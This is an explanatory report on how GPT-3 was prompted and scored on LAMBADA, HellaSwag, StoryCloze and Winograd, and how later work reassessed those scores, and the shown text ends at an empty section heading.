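# GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, StoryCloze and Winograd, and how later work reassessed them

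## GPT-3, the four tests and the scores reported in 2020

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI announced on 28 May 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that it could do many language tasks without task-specific training, given only a written prompt containing zero, one or several worked examples. They tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets. Four of these, LAMBADA, HellaSwag, StoryCloze and the Winograd schemas, test whether a model can identify how a short piece of English continues or what a word in it refers to. Their creators designed all four to require some understanding of the situation in the text, beyond knowledge of which words tend to occur together.

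### Language models, training and fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of a rarer one. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

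To produce text, a program picks a probable next token, appends it and repeats. A researcher can also use the model's probabilities to test it, by comparing how probable two endings are after the same story and counting the more probable one as the model's answer.

Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers it uses to compute probabilities. A training program runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. One measure of how well the model predicts text is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 3 means that the correct token received a probability of one third on geometric average.

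Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. In 2020 this was the usual way to get a high score on a benchmark. Brown and colleagues objected that it requires a new dataset for every task. They also argued that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can exploit accidental regularities in that set, so that its score exaggerates how well it does the underlying task. Their third objection was that people usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples to learn a task.

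The researchers therefore left GPT-3's weights unchanged and presented each task entirely through the prompt. The prompt contains no worked examples, or demonstrations, in the zero-shot setting, one in the one-shot setting and several in the few-shot setting. Doing a task from what the prompt contains, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Although the name suggests that the model learns the task from the prompt, the researchers left open whether it learns the task afresh from the demonstrations or recognises one it had already picked up in training.

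### The model and its training data

OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" normally means the largest. All eight share the basic design of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model of 1.5 billion parameters, with small changes. Each trained on 300 billion tokens and has a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text the model can take into account at once. The window limits how many demonstrations fit, usually to somewhere between 10 and 100.

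The training text came from five sources. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the mix. OpenAI filtered the archive's crawls from 2016 to 2019, reducing 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. WebText2, a smaller collection of web pages that OpenAI gathered by following links, made up 22%. Two collections of books from the internet, Books1 and Books2, made up 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3% (the rounded shares add up to 101). OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it judged to be higher quality, so during training the models went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

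### The four tests

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the last word of a passage from a novel. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (*The LAMBADA dataset*, 2016) kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed the word from the whole passage and nobody guessed it from the final sentence alone. In one item, a woman tells Chris that there is a step cut into the rock ahead, then raises her torch and says "there's more than a"; the missing word is "step". There are no answer options, so guessing a random word from the vocabulary scores 0%. Guessing a random word from the passage scores 1.6%, and guessing a random capitalised word from the passage, often a character's name, scores 7.3%.

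HellaSwag gives a short description of an activity and four possible continuations. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took the descriptions from video captions and the how-to site WikiHow, and added to each true continuation three machine-written ones selected to be hard for a model to reject. In one item, a woman and a girl are making cake pops in a kitchen. The right continuation is that they "bake them, then frost and decorate"; a wrong one has them frosting the cake "as they pan it". Random guessing would score 25%. People score 95.6%, and the best model tested in the paper, a fine-tuned BERT-Large, scored 47.3%.

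The Story Cloze Test (StoryCloze) presents four sentences of an everyday story and two possible endings. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, paid crowd workers to write both endings. In one story, Bob has an empty tank and an empty wallet, and a cashier covers his petrol until he can come back to pay. In one ending Bob believes that there are good people in the world, and in the other he contemplates how unfriendly the world is. Chance is 50%, and always choosing the first option scores 51.3% on the test set. The human score is 100%, but Mostafazadeh and colleagues had removed every item on which their checkers disagreed.

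A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, which changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern named the format after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Their paper, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Because the pronoun has two possible referents, random guessing would score 50% on average.

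### The scores

These are the accuracies of the 175-billion-parameter model, in per cent, beside the best result that OpenAI could find at the time.

| Test | Chance | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 (Turing-NLG, not fine-tuned) |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 (ALUM, fine-tuned) |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 (a BERT-based model, fine-tuned) |
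| Winograd | 50 | 88.3* | 89.7* | 88.6* | 90.1 (RoBERTa, fine-tuned) |

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put asterisks beside GPT-3's Winograd scores because they had found some of the schemas in the training data.

Of the four tests, GPT-3 set a record only on LAMBADA. Even in its best setting, it fell 6.3 points short of the record on HellaSwag and 4.1 points short on StoryCloze. On Winograd it scored 89.7% against a record of 90.1%, a difference of one item in a set of 273.

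The rows are not directly comparable, because guessing yields a much higher score on some tests than on others. Suppose a model gets a share *p* of the items right using the ability the test is meant to measure, and guesses blindly on the rest. If the chance level is *c*, its score is *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, so *p* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For the few-shot results, *p* is about 72% on HellaSwag, 75% on StoryCloze and 77% on Winograd, a much narrower spread than in the raw scores. The assumption of blind guessing is crude, though, and it fails if a model can rule out one or two of HellaSwag's four options without understanding the text.

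Demonstrations made a large difference only on LAMBADA, where several of them raised the score ten points above zero-shot, while a single one lowered it by almost four. From zero-shot to few-shot, StoryCloze gained 4.5 points, and HellaSwag and Winograd changed by less than half a point. Model size mattered on all four tests. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 33.7% with the smallest model to 78.9% with the largest on HellaSwag, from 63.3% to 83.2% on StoryCloze, and from 66.3% to 88.3% on Winograd.

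### Why the scores mattered in 2020

Fine-tuned models held three of the four earlier records. GPT-3's results were new because it came close to those three records with unchanged weights. Earlier systems had already scored high, especially on Winograd. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original schemas got 57.1% in 2018, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 90.1% a year later. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, also count several fine-tuned systems above 90% by 2019.

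LAMBADA was the only one of the four tests on which GPT-3 took the lead, and the only one where it did not have to beat a fine-tuned model. The previous record belonged to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, a language model with 17 billion parameters, which Microsoft had tested after pretraining alone.

That record had also been used as evidence in an argument about scale. Turing-NLG has about twice the parameters of Megatron, the previous leader, but raised LAMBADA accuracy only from 66.51% to 67.98%, according to the news item *bigger is better*. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, read this as a sign of diminishing returns. They argue that text alone, however much there is, leaves out much of what gives words their meaning, and that models also need perception, action and social contact. An early version of their essay described continued growth in hardware and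 data as "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted the line, cited GPT-3's zero-shot score of 76.2%, a gain of eight points, and said the path still looked promising to them.

Bisk and colleagues maintain their argument in the revised essay. They call the eight-point gain impressive but note that ten times the parameters still left 25% of the test unsolved, and that the slope was "quickly decreasing". OpenAI's own zero-shot results on LAMBADA support their point about the slope. Going from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 20.9 points, going to 13 billion added another 8.9, and going to 175 billion added 3.7. Gains inevitably flatten somewhat as a score nears its ceiling, but the share of remaining errors that each step removed also shrank, from over a third to about a seventh.

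Their 25% comes from the zero-shot score, but the same model left less than 14% unsolved when the prompt included several demonstrations. Their comparison with Turing-NLG is also a poor gauge of what parameters alone contribute. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, well under half the size of Turing-NLG, already scored 70.3% zero-shot. The training data also differed, and the step count and batch size Microsoft gives imply that Turing-NLG processed about 157 billion tokens, roughly half as many as each GPT-3 model. The small gain from Megatron to Turing-NLG and the large one from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 therefore probably both reflect more than scale.

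Readers at the time mostly took the optimistic view. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3's size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) stressed that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on some tasks, but not all. On HellaSwag, for example, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 79.3%, above the 75.4% of a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters but below the fine-tuned record holder.

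### From a score to an ability

All of this assumes that the scores measure the abilities the tests are meant to measure. Mostafazadeh and colleagues made that inference explicit for StoryCloze, writing that it is "safe to say" that a model which does well on it shows "some level of deeper story understanding". By the same reasoning, a high score on LAMBADA would show that a model can keep track of a long passage, one on HellaSwag that it has common sense about everyday activities, and one on Winograd that it has the background knowledge needed to work out what a pronoun refers to.

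A high score shows the ability only if three premises hold:

1. The items require the ability, so that no shortcut leads to the right answer without it.
2. The model had not met the items or their answers in training.
3. The scoring was fair, so that the number reflects what the model can do and not the way someone put the question.

The tests' makers worried about shortcuts from the start. Mostafazadeh and colleagues built StoryCloze because an older test, which asked for the missing event in a chain of events, was no longer informative. Ranking the candidates by how common they were in general, without regard to the story, did very well on it. Levesque and colleagues considered whether word order or vocabulary might give an answer away, and relied on the twin sentences to prevent this. "Big" and "small" appear in similar contexts, so word statistics should not help with an answer that changes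 when one word replaces the other. Whether such precautions worked has to be checked separately for each test.

"The Winograd Schema Challenge" described its schemas as "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of English text would be of little help in solving them, assuming nobody had posted the answers on the web. That assumption was doubtful by 2020, because all four tests had appeared by May 2019 and the web crawls used to train GPT-3 ran from 2016 to 2019.

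Unfair scoring can make a result too high or too low. Brown and colleagues concede that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form the answer should take without an example. On LAMBADA, an ordinary language model has no indication that exactly one word is missing, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations that are good English. With the same weights, GPT-3 scored 72.5% or 86.4% on LAMBADA depending on the prompt, so at least one of those scores does not accurately measure its ability to follow a passage.

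Because GPT-3 was tested without fine-tuning, it was less likely to rely on shortcuts peculiar to one dataset, but its training text could still have exposed it to the test items. A fine-tuned model trains on thousands of items built like those in the test and can learn their quirks. GPT-3 was given no demonstrations, one, or, in the few-shot setting, at most as many as fit in its context window, though it could still have used shortcuts found throughout English. Its training text was hundreds of billions of tokens of web pages and books, far too much for anyone to read through, and it included some of the test items.

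## How GPT-3 was prompted and how its answers were scored

GPT-3 outputs a probability for each possible next token. To score it on a test, OpenAI had to decide what text to put before each test item and how to turn the probabilities into an answer.

### The three settings

The three settings differ only in K, the number of demonstrations, which is zero for zero-shot, one for one-shot and several for few-shot. Brown and colleagues treated one-shot as a separate setting because people often receive a task with one example, as crowd workers commonly do.

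A zero-shot prompt, as OpenAI defines it, normally includes an instruction in plain English. GPT-3 apparently received no instruction on three of the four tests, because the sample items that Brown and colleagues print for HellaSwag, StoryCloze and Winograd consist only of the text to be continued. A model trained to continue text can attempt such items without an explanation of the task.

Fine-tuning uses examples to adjust the model's weights, producing a new model specialised for the task. Few-shot testing places the examples before the question in the prompt without changing the weights, so they affect only the answer to that prompt.

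"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" already had other meanings. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, called their tests zero-shot because they changed neither the model's weights nor its architecture. But their prompts for translation into French included pairs of English and French sentences, which would make the test few-shot by the 2020 definition. To avoid this ambiguity, Brown and colleagues defined the terms by the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

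"Few-shot learning" is an older term in machine learning that usually meant training a system on many related tasks so that it could learn a new one from a handful of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues considered their method related to this, with ordinary text supplying the broad range of tasks. However, the older term also covers some methods that use the examples to update the system's weights, which OpenAI's definition does not allow.

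### Building the prompt

For each test item in the few-shot setting, OpenAI's procedure had four steps:

1. Draw K other items at random.
2. Write out each one with its correct answer, and join them with one or two newlines.
3. Append the test item without its answer.
4. Compare the probabilities of the possible answers or, if there are no options, have the model produce one.

Each test item had its own randomly drawn demonstrations, so one unlucky draw could not greatly lower the overall score. The number and source of the demonstrations differed across the four tests.

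| Test | K | Source of the demonstrations | Items behind the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 15 | development set | test set |
| HellaSwag | 20 | training set | development set |
| StoryCloze | 70 | development set | test set |
| Winograd | 7 | the 273 test items themselves | the same 273 items |

A benchmark normally has a training set for fitting a model, a development set for adjusting the method and a test set for the final score. LAMBADA and StoryCloze had no labelled training set that OpenAI could use, so the demonstrations came from their development sets. HellaSwag does have a labelled training set. Brown and colleagues reported development scores wherever a test set was private and the model was too large to run on the test server.

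Winograd has only one set of items, so the demonstrations had to come from the test itself. This creates a small risk because most schemas have a twin with nearly the same wording. If the program excluded the test item and drew seven of the other 272, the twin was among them about 2.6% of the time, or for roughly seven items in the whole test. There is no sign that this helped, since the few-shot score was only one item higher than the zero-shot score.

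The demonstrations for the multiple-choice tests contained only correct answers. A few-shot StoryCloze prompt is therefore a series of complete, sensible stories followed by one without an ending, with nothing to indicate that the task is to choose between two endings.

The StoryCloze prompts probably held fewer than the reported 70 complete stories. The story about Bob and the cashier is 53 words long with its correct ending, so 70 stories of that length would come to about 3,700 words. Fitting 70 stories into the context window of 2,048 tokens would leave only about 29 tokens per story, or fewer than six per sentence. The reported K may be the number that OpenAI requested rather than the number that fit. The window did not limit the Winograd prompts, since seven demonstrations take up less than a tenth of it.

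OpenAI also used labelled data to choose K. More demonstrations usually but not always helped, so when a benchmark had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set. The few-shot scores on LAMBADA and StoryCloze therefore depended on more labelled items than the prompts contained. If the researchers tuned K on HellaSwag's development set, they used the same items that produced the reported score.

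*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) objects to this kind of tuning. When prompts were selected using only the few examples that a few-shot method is supposed to have, they barely beat random ones and did much worse than prompts selected with many held-out examples. The paper concludes that earlier work may have greatly overestimated what language models can do from a few examples. The objection applies less to choosing K alone, because trying a few values of one number leaves much less room for tuning than trying many wordings.

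### Scoring a multiple-choice item

For HellaSwag and StoryCloze, a program adds each option to the prompt in turn and runs the model to get the probability of each token in the option. It takes the option with the best score as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write anything.

Let *x* be the whole prompt, including any demonstrations, and let *a* be an option made up of the tokens a₁ to aₘ. The simplest score is the logarithm of the option's probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

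sum(*a*) = log P(a₁ | *x*) + log P(a₂ | *x*, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | *x*, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

Every probability below 1 has a negative logarithm, so each additional token lowers the sum and short options have an advantage. Per-token scoring corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens:

average(*a*) = sum(*a*) / m

The story about Bob shows how the two rules can give different answers. The probabilities below are invented, and each word or full stop counts as one token.

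| Ending | Invented probabilities, token by token | Sum of logs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob believed that there were good people in the world. | 0.5, 0.02, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −12.24 | **−1.11** |
| Bob contemplated how unfriendly the world was. | 0.5, 0.01, 0.3, 0.05, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | **−10.98** | −1.37 |

As a whole, the second ending is about three and a half times as probable as the first, so choosing by summed score gives the second ending, which is the wrong answer. Choosing by average score per token gives the first ending, because it has eleven tokens to the second's eight.

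Averaging is also biased, because it favors endings padded with predictable words. The words "in the world" have little to do with Bob's story, but they are easy to guess after "good people", so they raise the first ending's average and decide the answer in this invented example. Without them, and with the other probabilities unchanged, both endings would average −1.37.

Brown and colleagues write that they compared per-token likelihoods on most tasks. The exceptions they name do not include HellaSwag or StoryCloze, so they presumably used per-token likelihoods for those two. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe OpenAI's practice a little differently, as alternating between summed and per-token scores. They develop lm-eval, a widely used open-source program for testing language models, which follows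 GPT-3's procedure on many tasks. It also offers a score divided by the option's length in bytes, which does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

The exceptions were ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions, and RACE, a reading test taken from English exams. For these, OpenAI used a third rule:

score(*a*) = P(*a* | *x*) / P(*a* | "Answer: ")

The denominator is the probability of the option after a generic cue, without the question. Some phrases are likely in almost any context, so dividing by this probability measures how much the question raises the option's probability. OpenAI adopted the rule for these three datasets because it raised scores on their development sets, so the choice of scoring rule was also a form of tuning. None of the four scores covered in this report depends on this rule.

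LAMBADA offers no options to compare, so the model has to supply the missing word. The one-shot and few-shot prompts mark its place with a blank. For free-form answers in general, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which extends several continuations in parallel (four in this case) and keeps the most probable ones, with an adjustment for length. Biderman and colleagues explain that a tester can also check for an exact match without generating text, by running the passage with the correct word attached and checking whether each of that word's tokens was the model's top choice at its position.

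### Scoring a Winograd item

Partial evaluation, the method OpenAI used for Winograd, compares the same words in two different contexts. It comes from Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, whose approach Radford and colleagues had already followed for GPT-2. A program puts each candidate in place of the pronoun and asks how probable the rest of the sentence then is. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Grace has gladly swapped her sweater for the speaker's jacket. With the pronoun replaced, the next sentence has two versions:

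- "She thinks the **sweater** looks dowdy on her."
- "She thinks the **jacket** looks dowdy on her."

Grace is glad to be rid of the sweater, so "sweater" is correct. The text before the candidate is the same in both versions, and so is the text after it, "looks dowdy on her". For a candidate *c*, Trinh and Le define two scores:

full(*c*) = P(before, *c*, after)

partial(*c*) = P(after | before, *c*)

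The full score is the probability of the entire text. Splitting it up shows how the two are related:

full(*c*) = P(before) × P(*c* | before) × partial(*c*)

The first factor is the same for both candidates, so the two scores can rank the candidates differently only because of the second factor, the probability of the candidate word. Trinh and Le found that this factor often caused errors. In their example of a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase, a model might choose "suitcase" merely because "trophy" is rare in its training text.

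With invented probabilities, and again counting each word as one token, the Grace item could come out like this:

| Candidate | Candidate word | looks | dowdy | on | her | Partial score | Full score (without the shared factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweater | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **6.0 × 10⁻⁵** | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| jacket | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | **1.4 × 10⁻⁶** |

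Full scoring picks "jacket", because in this example "jacket" is three times as probable after "She thinks the". Partial evaluation ignores that and picks "sweater", by a factor of 2.5. *WinoDict* (2022) writes the same rule as a difference of logarithms:

ln P(after | before, *c*₁) − ln P(after | before, *c*₂)

If the difference is positive, the answer is *c*₁. With "sweater" as *c*₁, the difference is about 0.92. Both scores cover the same words, so the number of tokens does not matter. For that reason, *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, does not correct for length on Winogrande, a larger set of similar sentences.

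In the invented example, the whole difference comes from "dowdy", the special word that would change in the twin sentence. Trinh and Le compared the two versions word by word to see whether this also happened in their models. In 115 of 178 items the models got right, they could identify the special word by looking for the words whose probability differed most. They took this as a sign of common sense. The result shows that the decisions often depended on the right word, but a simple association between that word and one of the candidates would produce the same pattern.

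*WinoWhat* (2025), a study of Winogrande, raises the related objection that partial evaluation measures how plausible the following words are, and only indirectly which referent the model favours. "Dowdy" might describe sweaters more often than jackets, regardless of what Grace traded. The twin sentence offers some protection, because changing "dowdy" to "great" makes "jacket" the correct answer, so a model that favours "sweater" in both versions gets only one right.

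*WinoWhat* rewrote the sentences so that the missing word came last, and then scored the candidates themselves. The score no longer depends on the words that follow, but a common candidate again has an advantage over a rare one, a problem Trinh and Le had avoided.

### Options scored one at a time

All of these methods run the model separately on each option. When the program scores the ending about Bob's belief in good people, the prompt does not include the ending about the unfriendly world. The model therefore cannot compare the endings or choose one by elimination, and only the program compares them, using their finished scores.

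Scoring each option separately suits a model like GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text. The alternative is to print all the options in the prompt with letters and compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. The model must then connect each letter with the text beside it, which many older models did poorly. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model released in 2022, on the harder part of ARC. Its accuracy was 38.0% when they scored the options separately and 26.6%, close to chance, when they used letters.

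*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that the lettered format is better for models that can handle letters. Scoring each option separately mixes up how likely a text is to be the answer with how likely it is as English. It also needs some correction for length or commonness, and it takes more computation. The lettered format can score every option in one run and needs no length correction. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) adds that this format is closer to how people take a multiple-choice test.

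Chat models are mostly scored on their written replies instead. The prompt contains the question, usually with all the options, and a program extracts the chosen answer from the model's reply. One reason is that many companies do not let outsiders see the probabilities their models compute, so testers have only the reply to score. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, for example, ranks the options by likelihood for models with downloadable weights and uses written answers for closed ones.

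*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, uses different scoring methods depending on how a model was trained. It uses likelihoods, corrected for length in bytes, for models trained only to continue text, and written answers for models trained to follow instructions. GPT-3's scoring method is thus still used for models of its kind. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of how to test such models, still includes it alongside the lettered format.

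Biderman and colleagues warn that when a model writes out its answer, results vary with the format of the prompt and the method of extracting the answer. A chat model may pick the right ending and still lose the point because the scoring program cannot find a letter in its reply, whereas likelihood scoring always yields a choice. But a chat model shown all four HellaSwag endings can compare them, which GPT-3 could not. GPT-3's 79.3% and a chat model's score on the same HellaSwag items therefore come from different tasks, and the gap between them partly reflects the change of method.

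## LAMBADA: predicting the last word of a passage

GPT-3's record score on LAMBADA was partly due to how OpenAI formatted the passages, because the prompt affects how easily a model can infer that exactly one word is missing.

### Choosing the passages

Paperno and colleagues took their passages from BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, so that general knowledge and familiarity with famous books would help little. After removing duplicates and offensive material, they had 5,325 novels. They used half as training text for the models they planned to test and took the passages from the other half, so that no model could learn about a character elsewhere in the same book. This precaution works only for models trained on the training half alone, and GPT-3 was trained on much larger collections of books.

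A passage consists of a context followed by a target sentence, whose last word is the answer. The context is the smallest number of complete sentences that add up to at least 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks). On average, the context has 4.6 sentences and the whole passage has about 75 tokens.

Four simple language models made the first selection. If any of them gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more, the researchers dropped the passage as too easy. Crowd workers then judged more than 200,000 of the remaining passages in three steps:

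1. One person read the whole passage and guessed the last word. The passage stayed in only if the guess was right.
2. A second person did the same.
3. Up to ten others saw only the target sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed in only if none of them found the word.

About one passage in 25 survived all three steps. That left 10,022 passages, 5,153 of which make up the test set. Only the exact word counted as correct, because judging synonyms on this scale would have been too difficult and expensive.

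The first step removed about 85% of the passages and the second another 6 to 7%. The second reader therefore missed the word in roughly two fifths of the passages the first reader had solved, so a single correct guess was weak evidence that the context determines the word. Two correct guesses are better evidence, but some passages must still have been kept because of lucky guesses.

### What an item requires

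In one passage, a woman tells a man she thought she was going to "lose the baby". He says he was scared too, which surprises her because they had not planned the baby. He replies, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ____?" The missing word is "miscarriage".

The last sentence alone could end in "drink", "dog" or hundreds of other nouns. The words that determine the answer, "lose the baby", come 38 words before the gap. This is a long-range dependency, meaning that the right word depends on much earlier text. One of the four filtering models was a 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the three before it, in this case "to have a". Paperno and colleagues point out that the item also requires some grammar, since the article "a" rules out "abortion".

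Most items are less demanding than this one, because the missing word is already in the context. That is true of more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, but of fewer than 15% of the passages the crowd workers started with. Names make up 48% of the answers, and all of them occur earlier in the passage. Another 37% of the answers are common nouns. Verbs, adjectives and adverbs are rare, partly because people can often guess them from the last sentence alone.

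In one item whose answer is a name, several people are discussing a craftsman, and the reader has to say who adds "And Polish, to boot". The answer is Gabriel, but he and Heather have each spoken once already, and nothing clearly favours him over her. If readers had guessed at random among the three named speakers, two in a row would have picked Gabriel one time in nine. The filter started with over 200,000 passages, so it will have let through a number of items like this.

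### From under 1% to 63%

No language model that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016 got more than 0.1% of the items right. The same models did well on a control set of unfiltered passages from the same novels, where an LSTM, a neural network then standard for text, predicted 21.9% of the last words. The researchers concluded that the models were good at ordinary prediction but failed when they needed the broader context. They also acknowledged that standard language models were "bound to fail" on LAMBADA by design, because the first filter had removed the passages such models found easy. The near-zero scores are therefore weaker evidence of the passages' difficulty than they seem.

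Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the first large gain in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* by treating LAMBADA as a reading test in which the model must choose a word from the passage. This raised the best score to 49%, from the 7.3% achieved by guessing random capitalised words. Their models did well when the answer was a name in the context.

*Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019) describes how such a system chooses an answer. The system gives every position in the context a probability of holding the answer, adds up the probabilities of all positions with the same word, and picks the word with the highest total. It cannot get an item right if the answer is not in the context, which Radford and colleagues found to be the case for 19% of the items.

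By 2018 researchers were using both sets of rules. *Universal Transformers* (2018), which introduced a new network design, calls them language modelling and reading comprehension. Its models scored 19% on language modelling, where they had to predict the word freely, and 56.25% on reading comprehension, where they chose it from the context.

GPT-2 then reached 52.66% with free prediction. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong predictions were good continuations of the sentence but could not be its last word. For example, one LAMBADA passage describes people dancing in a courtyard and ends with "Aside from writing, I've always loved". The answer is "dancing", but the sentence could just as well continue with "to dance", so "to" is a sensible prediction of the next word.

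A person who sees a gap followed by a full stop knows that the sentence ends there. Probability theory shows how a model would have to take this into account. For a candidate word *w*,

P(*w* | passage, sentence ends after one word) ∝ P(*w* | passage) × P(sentence ends | passage, *w*)

A plain language model answers with the first factor alone. Invented probabilities for the dancing item show the difference.

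| Next word | P(word) | P(sentence then ends) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| live | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| dancing | 0.08 | 0.5 | **0.04** |

GPT-2's developers used a cruder correction, a stop-word filter. It prevented the model from answering with very common words such as "to" and "the", which rarely end a sentence. The filter raised GPT-2's accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24%, a new record. It would not have fixed the invented example, because "live" (as in "live music") is not a stop word and would have been the most probable answer left.

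### GPT-3's fill-in-the-blank prompt

Brown and colleagues addressed the problem by changing the prompt. In the one-shot and few-shot settings, they replaced the missing word with a blank, followed by an arrow and the answer. In one demonstration, Alice goes to visit her friend, whose name is left blank, and "Bob" follows the arrow. After several such examples, a model can infer that the answer is always a single word. The zero-shot setting used the passage without a blank, so it differs from the other two settings in both format and the absence of demonstrations.

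The effect depended on the size of the model. These are the accuracies in per cent.

| Parameters | Zero-shot (plain text) | One-shot (blank) | Few-shot (blank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 350 million | 54.3 | 47.1 | 40.4 |
| 760 million | about 60 | 52.6 | 63.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 61.1 | 78.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 65.4 | 79.1 |
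| 13 billion | 72.5 | 69.0 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

The fill-in-the-blank format cut the smallest model's score almost in half, and the model did no better with fifteen demonstrations than with one. For models with 2.7 billion parameters or more, several demonstrations added 9 to 11 points. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored higher with several demonstrations than the largest model did with none, though the largest is 65 times its size.

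Few-shot accuracy did not rise steadily with model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model scored six points lower than the 760-million-parameter model, and the next size up scored 21 points higher than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The test has more than 5,000 items, so the six-point drop is too large to attribute to chance in which passages were included. Brown and colleagues do not explain it.

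At every model size, GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one demonstration than with none. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that all the models may need several examples to recognise the pattern. A single example in an unusual layout makes the prompt less like ordinary prose, which the model predicts well, without making the task clear.

Perplexity moved in the same direction, at 3.00 zero-shot, 3.35 one-shot and 1.92 few-shot, against 8.63 for GPT-2. GPT-3 therefore gave the right word a geometric average probability of 33%, 30% and 52%, respectively. Part of the few-shot improvement may have nothing to do with understanding the passage. Suppose the demonstrations only taught the model to rule out words that cannot end the sentence, and it divided their probability among the remaining words in proportion to what each already had. The change from 3.00 to 1.92 would then mean that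 the excluded words had held about 36% of the probability. That figure is believable because GPT-2's errors were mostly of this kind, and its stop-word filter brought a similar gain of 10.6 points in accuracy.

### Whether the blank changes the task

The blank arguably makes the test fairer. The people who guessed the words in 2016 knew they were looking for one final word, and the prompt gives the model the same information without revealing the answer.

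But fifteen demonstrations from LAMBADA's development set also show what kind of word the answer tends to be. On average, about twelve have an answer that appears earlier in the passage, and about seven have a name as the answer. A model could learn from them to repeat a name or noun from the passage, which helps on LAMBADA because of how Paperno and colleagues selected the items, but would help much less in ordinary fiction. Repetition is not enough by itself, as the low score for random capitalised words shows, but it considerably narrows the choice for a model that can already follow some of the story.

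An experiment could separate the two effects by taking the demonstrations from unfiltered passages, such as those in the control set. The model would still learn that one word is missing, but not that the word usually appears earlier in the passage. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the ten-point gain comes from a fairer question and how much from hints about the dataset.

Brown and colleagues also report an 18-point gain over Turing-NLG, but this includes the effect of the new format. The eight-point zero-shot gain is the fairer comparison with earlier language models.

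### Two versions of the text

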